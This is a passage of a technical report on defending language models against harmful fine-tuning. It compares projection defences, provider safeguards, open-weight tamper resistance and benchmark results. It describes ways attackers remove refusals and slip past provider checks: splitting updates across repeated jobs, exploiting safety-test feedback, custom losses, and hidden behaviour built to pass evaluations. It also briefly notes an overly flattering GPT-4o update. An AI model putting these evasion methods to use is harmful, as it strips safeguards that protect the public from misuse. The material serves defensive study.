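The closest published test is in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It tested two ordinary attackers and two adaptive ones, called "spread" and "projected". For comparison, the researchers also shrank each update to the length of its projection without changing its direction. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that the model coherently refused, so higher is better. The ranges cover three runs, or two for the projected attacker.

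| Attacker | Projection | Shrinking only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first type | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, second type | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Adaptive, spread | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Adaptive, projected | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Under ordinary attacks, projection restored many more refusals than shrinking the updates did, which is good evidence that the alignment subspace matters. This partly resolves the earlier doubt about whether Safe LoRA merely weakens updates.

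Projection restored refusals against the adaptive attackers, but did no better than shrinking the update. A random subspace of the same size did about as well against the projected attacker, at 94–96%. The researchers used a threshold of 1, which edits essentially every layer, and projection left only 8% of the length of the spread attacker's update. Cutting an update that far almost cancels the fine-tuning, so a customer with a legitimate task would probably lose most of what the model had learned. A threshold that edits fewer layers might not restore the refusals.

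These attackers probably also had more control than a customer does, since spreading or projecting an update normally requires changing the training procedure. The results are therefore better evidence about the geometry of the defence than about what someone could achieve by uploading data.

Besides the poisoned repair question, *Safety at One Shot* tested harmful answers disguised with safe-sounding openings or misleading endings. The repair brought Llama's attack success rate to zero for both disguises, but left Mistral's at 19.2% and 22.8%. All of this data contained harmful answers, and the paper leaves defences against adaptive adversaries to future work. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied the training settings, the loss and the order of benign and harmful data. Its range of attacks is a good model for other tests, although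 a customer who only uploads data can't change the loss. Its defence prepares the model before fine-tuning rather than projecting updates.

No published test appears to cover a customer who controls only the data, knows which projection the provider uses and chooses harmless-looking examples to get around it. A provider therefore can't tell from the low scores for SafeGrad, SPF, SPARD and GuardSpace how these methods would perform against such a customer.

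### What a fair test would report

A fair test would state exactly what the attacker knows, and ideally repeat the experiment with more and less knowledge. Comparing an attacker who knows only the method with one who also has the weights and the reference set would show whether keeping those secret helps the defence. The provider's content filter should run throughout, since the attacker can't train on data that the filter rejects.

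The main result should be the highest harmful score the attacker achieved, along with the number of datasets they tried. An average understates the risk if the attacker can submit several jobs and keep the most harmful model. In the *LoX* experiment, the average was 42%, but an attacker with three attempts would have had a model that complied with 77% of harmful prompts.

Evaluations should also compare each projection with an update shrunk to the same length, a random projection, and fine-tuning with a few added safe examples. The first two comparisons show whether the chosen subspace contributes anything, and the third shows whether a simpler method works as well. Harmful test prompts should come from outside the reference set and include the framing the attacker trained on, because a model may refuse ordinary prompts but comply with prompts that use that framing.

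Defences and attacks both have to leave the model useful to count as successful. A defence that keeps 8% of an update may look safe only because it has removed what the model learned about the customer's task along with the harm, and a repaired model may refuse harmless questions. An attack that leaves the model incoherent has also failed. Hu and colleagues assume that the provider's safety evaluation is accurate, and exclude attacks designed to pass it while hiding harmful behaviour. Researchers have already demonstrated such attacks, so a full test would have to include them.

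## Closed fine-tuning services: what the provider controls

Projection protects a model only if the attacker can't skip or undo it. In a closed fine-tuning service, the provider trains the model on its own computers and lets customers use the result without giving them the weights. Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for this arrangement and cite OpenAI's service as their example. OpenAI is now closing that service, but Google and Amazon still offer similar ones.

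### A fine-tuning job at OpenAI

The customer first uploads a file of example prompts and answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The smallest attack by Qi and colleagues also used ten, so the minimum does not stop an attacker. The customer then chooses a base model, a training method and a few settings, such as the number of epochs.

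OpenAI screens the file before training. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes a rejection message that lists "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" as one possible reason. This suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few such examples. If the file passes, OpenAI's computers calculate the gradients and change the weights, using code the customer can't edit.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, threats and propaganda. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. This feedback helps an honest customer fix the data, but it also helps an attacker. If the model passes, the customer gets an identifier for sending it prompts.

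| Stage | What the customer decides | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data submission | Which examples to upload | Format and minimum size |
| Screening | Whether to revise a rejected file | What to reject |
| Training | Base model, method and a few settings | Which models to offer, the training code and any projection |
| Evaluation | Any additional tests | Safety tests and pass thresholds |
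| Deployment | What to use the model for | Whether to run the model at all |
| Monitoring | How to supervise its own users | What to look for and when to cut off access |

OpenAI also saves usable copies of the model from the last three epochs. SafeGrad and GuardSpace would protect these copies automatically, because they act throughout training. Safe LoRA edits only the finished update, so the provider would have to run it on each saved copy.

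### Why the provider needs both the update and the weights

If the provider computes the update, the customer can't delete the projection from the training code. If the provider also keeps the weights, the customer can't retrain the finished model elsewhere without the projection.

A provider that keeps the weights has some control even when the customer does the training. Suppose a customer trains an adapter BA on their own computer and asks the provider to run it. The provider can't use SafeGrad, which has to change each gradient during training, but it can run Safe LoRA on the finished adapter before using it. It can also multiply the adapter by GuardSpace's projector P. With an exact projector in every layer, GuardSpace's guarantee for the reference prompts still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the customer obtained B and A. Because the adapter wasn't trained with the projector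 in place, it would probably do the customer's task less well than one that was.

Repeated fine-tuning jobs can weaken a defence even when the provider controls it completely. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. AsFT's penalty is λ times the squared length of the update outside the alignment direction, so a single job that moves the weights a distance d outside that direction incurs a penalty of λd². If ten jobs each move the weights a tenth of the way and the provider measures each job from its own starting point, the penalties total only λd²/10. The provider can prevent this by always measuring from the original aligned model. SafeGrad's KL loss also needs the original model as its reference, because otherwise it would preserve damage from earlier jobs.

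### OpenAI's withdrawal

In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues listed six companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI has since set out a timetable for ending its self-serve platform:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From 2 July 2026, neither could organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
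- After 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, eight days after new fine-tuning jobs end, although some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for several other fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023.

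*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reasons OpenAI gave developers by email, none of which concerns safety: newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", prompting is now cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning.

Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss argues that a few specialist companies are training models more than ever, on their own clusters, while most developers now adjust the prompts and tools around a model instead of training it. If that is right, much of the remaining fine-tuning is moving to clusters where no outside provider could impose a projection.

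### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. The capabilities Google listed that month for its newer Gemini 4 models did not include fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can choose the number of epochs, the adapter size and a multiplier for the learning rate. Google runs the tuned model on its own servers. Customers can request an automatic evaluation after training, and the example in the guide measures fluency.

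Google also monitors how customers use its models. Since 11 November 2026, a company that resells access to Gemini has been able to label its requests with an anonymous identifier for each user. Google can then trace a violation to one user instead of acting against the company's whole project. This could be useful for fine-tuned models too, because one customer's model may serve thousands of people.

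AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers can fine-tune through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. They include several of Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. In February 2026, Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock to open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). Bedrock may use automated systems to detect abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

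Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and sets its own schedule for them. In February, Microsoft (2026) planned to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still adding features and regions to its fine-tuning service.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, gives the clearest description of safeguards. Before training, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check, even if they have permission to adjust the filters on a deployed model.

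No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses projection. The safeguards that OpenAI and Microsoft document check the training data and the resulting model, but do not restrict the weight updates. A provider could use projection without announcing it, so this is only weak evidence that none do. Still, the low harmful scores reported for projection defences come from research experiments, and we shouldn't assume that any commercial service gives the same protection.

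### Custom training loops and downloadable models

Some services give customers more control over training than OpenAI's standard method does. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a rule that scores answers. OpenAI's system generates several answers to each prompt and updates the model to favour those with higher scores. OpenAI still computes the update, so it could apply a projection. But it would need to inspect the grader as well as the prompts, because the grader could reward harmful answers. The main projection defences were tested on training with fixed target answers, and their results may not hold for reinforcement fine-tuning.

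Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes a service in which customers control the training algorithm, while Tinker assigns the work to processors and recovers from crashes. According to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, customers can also download the trained weights. Tinker offers open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, so customers could train them elsewhere.

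A provider can let customers write their own loss functions without giving them the weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that a service designed like Tinker allows many kinds of research without direct access to the model. The provider of such a service could keep the weights and project every gradient before applying it. This would still protect the model less than in a standard service, because a customer who writes the loss function has far more influence over the gradient than one who only supplies text. For example, the customer could write a loss that directly rewards moving away from refusals on prompts missing from the reference set. The provider could limit this by allowing only a few approved loss functions, but customers would then lose some of the freedom that attracted them.

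| Arrangement | Who designs the training | Who has the trained weights | Projection the provider could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard closed service | Provider | Provider | Any method |
| Customer supplies a grader | Provider, guided by the grader | Provider | Any method, but largely untested here |
| Customer writes the training loop, no download | Customer | Provider | On gradients the service computes, or on the finished update |
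| Customer writes the loop and downloads the model | Customer | Both | None that lasts after download |

After someone downloads a model's weights, the provider has to rely on its contract. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* sets conditions on the use of its released weights and any modified versions. The company's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbid customers to fine-tune some proprietary models that it hosts or to obtain their weights.

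Amazon offers several arrangements between these extremes. In *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, AWS invites customers of its SageMaker AI service to write their own training loops. Its Nova Forge service also lets them start from early versions of Amazon's Nova models, saved during pre-training or later stages. A version saved before safety alignment has no refusals for projection to protect. SafeGrad would copy the answers of an unaligned model, and Safe LoRA would have no alignment difference to use. The provider would have to align the model after the customer's training, or supply the safe behaviour from another model.

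Amazon documents a set of safety tools rather than a projection. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a toolkit for aligning models with Amazon's guidelines during training and moderating their answers during use. When customers run these models through SageMaker, Amazon also uses automated classifiers to look for harmful content, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Moderation during use has an advantage over projection because it doesn't depend on how the customer trained the model, but it works only while the model stays on Amazon's servers.

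Amazon already withholds model weights from customers for one kind of training. AWS's *Customizing with SageMaker Python SDK* describes "restricted model packages", which hold the results of reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. Customers can use the model within authorised AWS services but cannot download, export or view its weights. Other training methods return a storage path to the trained model, but the path alone does not establish whether a customer can copy the model. The restricted packages show that a provider can let customers guide quite complicated training and still keep the weights.

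### What projection would cost a provider

The extra computation ranges from very little with Safe LoRA or SPARD to nearly four times the usual GPU memory-time with SafeGrad's KL loss. A provider can compute GuardSpace's projector once per base model and reuse it for every customer.

GuardSpace may cost more when customers use the model. A provider can save memory by keeping one copy of the original weights W and adding a small adapter for each customer. GuardSpace replaces W with W′ = W − B₀A₀P, but the provider can rearrange the layer's weights as

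W′ + BAP = W + (BA − B₀A₀)P.

The part after W is an ordinary adapter with up to twice the rank of BA. With the 128 components that Zhang and colleagues used, its rank could reach 256, so it would take up to 32 times as much storage as the rank-8 adapters in their LoRA baseline. Using fewer components would reduce the storage needed but might also reduce accuracy.

Honest customers would lose some accuracy. SafeGrad made about five more mistakes than ordinary fine-tuning on 872 test film reviews. But those runs all included harmful training data, so they don't directly measure the loss for an honest customer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only benign data, and Safe LoRA reduced accuracy more often than not in their tests. Most customers would get no benefit from the defense if their training wasn't going to damage the model's safety anyway.

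Projection could reduce performance much more on some legitimate tasks. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its screening rejected a file with 70 violent examples that were essential to a classifier Ayala's organisation was building. Projection would not reject the file, but it might still hinder the training. GuardSpace is designed to keep the model's responses to harmful prompts unchanged, and a classifier of violent text has to learn new responses to rather similar inputs. SafeGrad might interfere less if learning the labels does not conflict with refusing harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tested either method on such a task.

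Current safeguards also cause problems for customers who appear to be honest. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the rejected examples. Another customer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, reported that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests after training with data and settings that had passed before. The reply was that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. We can't tell from these individual complaints how common such errors are.

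Projection could reduce one of these drawbacks by preventing accidental damage that would otherwise make a model fail its final test. But when projection goes wrong, the customer gets a less accurate model and no error message. The provider could report how much of each update it removed, which would help customers diagnose the problem but also give attackers useful feedback.

The provider also has to maintain the reference set. It can reuse the same prompts for a new base model, but has to recompute the projector or safety gradients, choose new thresholds and repeat the tests. It also has to add prompts as new kinds of misuse appear. OpenAI's 13 categories range from sexual content to propaganda, and a reference set made up mostly of requests for criminal instructions might not cover them all.

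A provider using projection would need separate reference sets for customers with special permissions. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* explains that some customers can have content moderation adjusted for two Nova models, while Amazon keeps what it considers essential safeguards. The provider would have to remove the newly permitted prompts from those customers' reference sets. This might not be enough, because refusals on different topics share many of the same directions, so protecting the remaining refusals could also preserve the ones the customer is allowed to change.

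## Open weights: why the constraint does not travel with the model

A closed service can enforce projection because the provider controls the training or at least applies the resulting update to the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up both kinds of control. Projection is part of the training procedure, while a downloaded model contains only weights and a description of how to combine them, neither of which restricts how the weights may change. Someone who trains the model with ordinary code therefore trains it without projection.

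### After projected training ends

If a company fine-tunes a model with GuardSpace and publishes the result, the frozen weights and the adapter add up to one ordinary matrix in each layer. Anyone who trains the model further can change that matrix in any direction, including those the projector blocked. The published model may refuse harmful requests reliably, but the method does not make those refusals resist further training.

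The model's safety behaviors could be easier to lose after fine-tuning with the projector. Let P be the projector onto the blocked directions and g the gradient of the company's fine-tuning loss. Training with the projector moves the weights along −(I − P)g, so it settles where (I − P)g = 0, and any remaining gradient lies entirely in the blocked subspace. If someone then continues training on the same data with plain gradient steps and no projector, the first step is entirely along blocked directions.

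The earlier two-weight example, with fine-tuning loss x + xy and safety loss 4y², shows the same effect, although it has no such resting point. From the original weights, the first unprojected step leaves y at zero. After projected training has moved x to −1, the gradient is (1, −1), so the first unprojected step of size η raises y by η and the safety loss by 4η². A researcher could measure how strongly real tasks pull in blocked directions by switching the projector off at the end of a run and continuing to train.

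A developer who releases a chat model without fine-tuning it for a customer has no update to project. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) concludes that defences applied during or after fine-tuning are mainly for commercial services, because an open-weight developer cannot enforce them. That leaves changes made before release, which the developer can't correct later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, but that it could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

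### Two ways to build in resistance

Harmful fine-tuning is useful to an attacker only if the resulting model is both compliant and capable. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by which of these properties each is designed to prevent.

The first strategy, anchoring, is meant to make harmful training ineffective. Booster, for example, simulates one harmful training step while the developer aligns the model, and penalises the resulting fall in the loss on harmful answers. For a step of length η, that fall is about η times the length of the harmful gradient, so the penalty favours weights where the gradient is small. Vaccine instead disturbs the model's internal vectors during safety training so that its refusals survive such disturbances.

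A small gradient at the released weights may not stay small during fine-tuning. Suppose the harmful loss has a slope of 0.01 for a distance of 1 and a slope of 1 after that. With a step size of 0.1, training needs 1,000 steps to cross the flat stretch, then lowers the loss by 1 in the next ten. In a test that stopped after 900 steps, the defence would appear almost completely successful. Zloczower and colleagues offer this kind of plateau as one possible mechanism and don't claim that every anchoring defence produces it.

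*LoX* also belongs to this group. It strengthens the main alignment directions before release, and is the method most similar to projection that a developer can build into released weights. The weights can therefore include the strengthened directions, but they can't enforce the projection constraint when someone later fine-tunes the model.

The second strategy, self-destruction, lets harmful training proceed but is meant to make it ruin the model's general abilities. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for ordinary tasks conflict, so learning harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. SafeGrad removes this kind of conflict, though between different objectives. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in general conversation. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant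 text, so that unlearning this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

Antibody has two stages, and only the first can be used with open models. Before release, it flattens the harmful loss and trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During later fine-tuning, it weights training examples differently. This second stage works only if the provider runs the training, so Zloczower and colleagues classify only the first.

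### Seventy-two defended runs

They then tested Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and two other anchoring methods (VAA and a form of unlearning) on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Every attack fine-tuned the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at one of three learning rates. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the request. They measured capability with 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

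The harm score rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference after three epochs. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The attacker did even better against Vaccine on Llama-2. At the highest learning rate, the harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 45.1% to 53.7%.

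The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harm score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model answered only 42.5% of the capability questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr, so the developer would have given up a lot of capability for that resistance. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, VAA's harm score peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have little use for a model that does about as well as guessing on four-option questions. CTRAP also aims to destroy the model's capability, but it was much less effective on Zephyr, where capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1% while the harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

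Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker trains for longer, and concluded that most defences delay harm rather than prevent it. I think their results are somewhat worse for the defences than that. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, so there was often little delay.

The experiment ran each combination only once, and the capability questions were also used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. The attack was mild for someone who has the weights, since they can change much more than the learning rate and the length of training. None of the six defences tried to erase harmful information from the model's internal vectors, so the results don't cover defences of that type.

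### Wider searches and a proved limit

TamperBench, which grew out of *SafeTuneBed*, gives the attacker more choice. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. For every model, the worst result exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences. The defences' developers had released the weights for these five, so poor reimplementation can't explain their failure.

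Without the limit on lost capability, some attacks produced models that scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone do harm.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why one broad class of built-in defences, those that slow training down, can't stop a determined attacker. The paper's own version, SpecDef, enlarges some of a layer's singular values and adds a second layer that cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same but its loss becomes much more sharply curved.

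Gradient descent has to take smaller steps where curvature is high. Suppose the loss has curvature 20,000 in one direction and curvature 2 in another, which the attacker needs. A safe step size for the first direction is 1/20,000. At that size, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the remaining error in the second direction, so halving it takes about 7,000 steps. Without the sharp direction, a step size of 1/2 would remove the whole error in one step.

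SpecDef slows training for someone who isn't trying to get around it. But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that control training speed, but it doesn't rule out a built-in defence that works in some other way.

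Other methods offered little resistance even without such knowledge. Rosati and colleagues retrained nine defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology, which the defences had tried to suppress. The models initially answered between 20% and 34% of the test questions correctly. At one of the learning rates, all nine passed 60% within an average of 23 to 70 steps. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps, while developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more.

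### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because they prepare for attacks that are too short, a developer could prepare for longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the real model, with weights θ, to lower

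½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore has to answer safely both as it is and after the simulated attack. PATCHER reuses each δ for 1,000 steps before simulating a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. This takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Simulated attacks of only 50 steps gave no robust protection, which supports the view that short simulations are part of the problem.

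In the main tests, the attack trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, for this standard attack and for variants that each changed one aspect of it.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples from a second source | 55.6% | 34.6% |
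| Harmful examples from a third source | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| General instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Harmful examples after the mathematics | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Different training loss, first setting | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Different training loss, second setting | 40.7% | 42.1% |

PATCHER helped most against attacks like those it had simulated. It still outperformed ordinary safety training when attackers trained for more steps on the same examples, which is encouraging given what Zloczower and colleagues found. But larger attack datasets weakened the defence, and attacks that used a different training loss removed nearly all of its advantage.

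PATCHER's advantage also depends on which model grades the answers. The 30-point gap in the first row is based on grades from Qwen3-Max alone. When four other language models graded the results of the standard attack, PATCHER still came first, but its lead over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 points. Human labels agreed reasonably well with Qwen3-Max, so the larger gap isn't necessarily wrong. Still, I would not treat PATCHER as a solution to the durability problem until someone outside the team has attacked it.

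### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences described so far mostly try to keep a model from using abilities it already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. According to Casper and colleagues, this can protect a model more durably when it covers a whole scientific field, and some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering hasn't worked as well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, and refusal is the behaviour that projection protects.

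Filtering has other weaknesses. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when its prompt included a relevant document, and one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues also point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, because enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards.

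### Voluntary use by people who hold the weights

Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidents from stopping motivated attackers, and projection looks much better suited to preventing accidents. A hospital or software company that fine-tunes an open model usually doesn't want to remove the model's refusals. It can add SafeGrad to its training code, or run Safe LoRA on the finished adapter, and it has no reason to switch either off. The original developer could help by publishing a reference set or a ready-made projector with the weights. No one would have to use them, but they would save honest users some work.

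Such users can weaken a model's refusals even when they train it on harmless data. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) introduce SafeTune, a software library that brings together many defences and repairs. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data in up to five subject areas, making 16 combinations of model and subject. The average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts fell in 15 of them. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's, so a user can't predict the damage from the subject alone.

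The table gives refusal rates for four of these combinations, so higher is better. Task arithmetic repairs a finished model by adding back a weight change associated with alignment. NPO trains the finished model to avoid harmful answers.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | No defence | SafeGrad | Task arithmetic | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
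| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 93.6% | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 89.0% | 68.0% | 99.1% |

SafeGrad did well in all four, and its models scored 8.9 points higher in mathematics and 10.1 points higher in law than those trained without a defence. Safe LoRA matched the gain in mathematics. This is some of the best evidence that projection can help a cooperative user, but Seth and colleagues label the method "SafeGrad" in their table and "SafeGrad/Vaccine" in the text, so it isn't clear that projection alone produced these results. The refusal rates also exceed those of the original models. That could mean better safety or a general readiness to refuse, and the comparison gives no matching figures for harmless questions.

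In the SafeTune tests, AsFT and six other training-time methods barely improved on undefended fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less. The AsFT paper reported much better results, but on different models and mostly with harmful examples in the data. All the SafeTune figures come from single runs with one LoRA recipe, so testing several methods on one's own model is better than relying on this ranking.

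Someone who downloads a model that another group has already fine-tuned has fewer options. SafeGrad and AsFT can no longer be used because they work during fine-tuning, but Safe LoRA can still work if the user has the base model, the chat model and the finished update.

General safety tests may miss the damage that matters most to a particular user. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, it fell from 8.3% to zero, and 95.8% of the answers contained biased justifications. A projection built from a standard list of criminal requests might well not have prevented this, so a lender would need to add its own examples to the reference set.

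Voluntary protection also has to be reapplied each time the model is fine-tuned. Open models often pass through several groups, each of which fine-tunes the previous group's version and publishes its own. Even if one group takes care to preserve the model's refusals, the next can accidentally remove them with a single ordinary training run.
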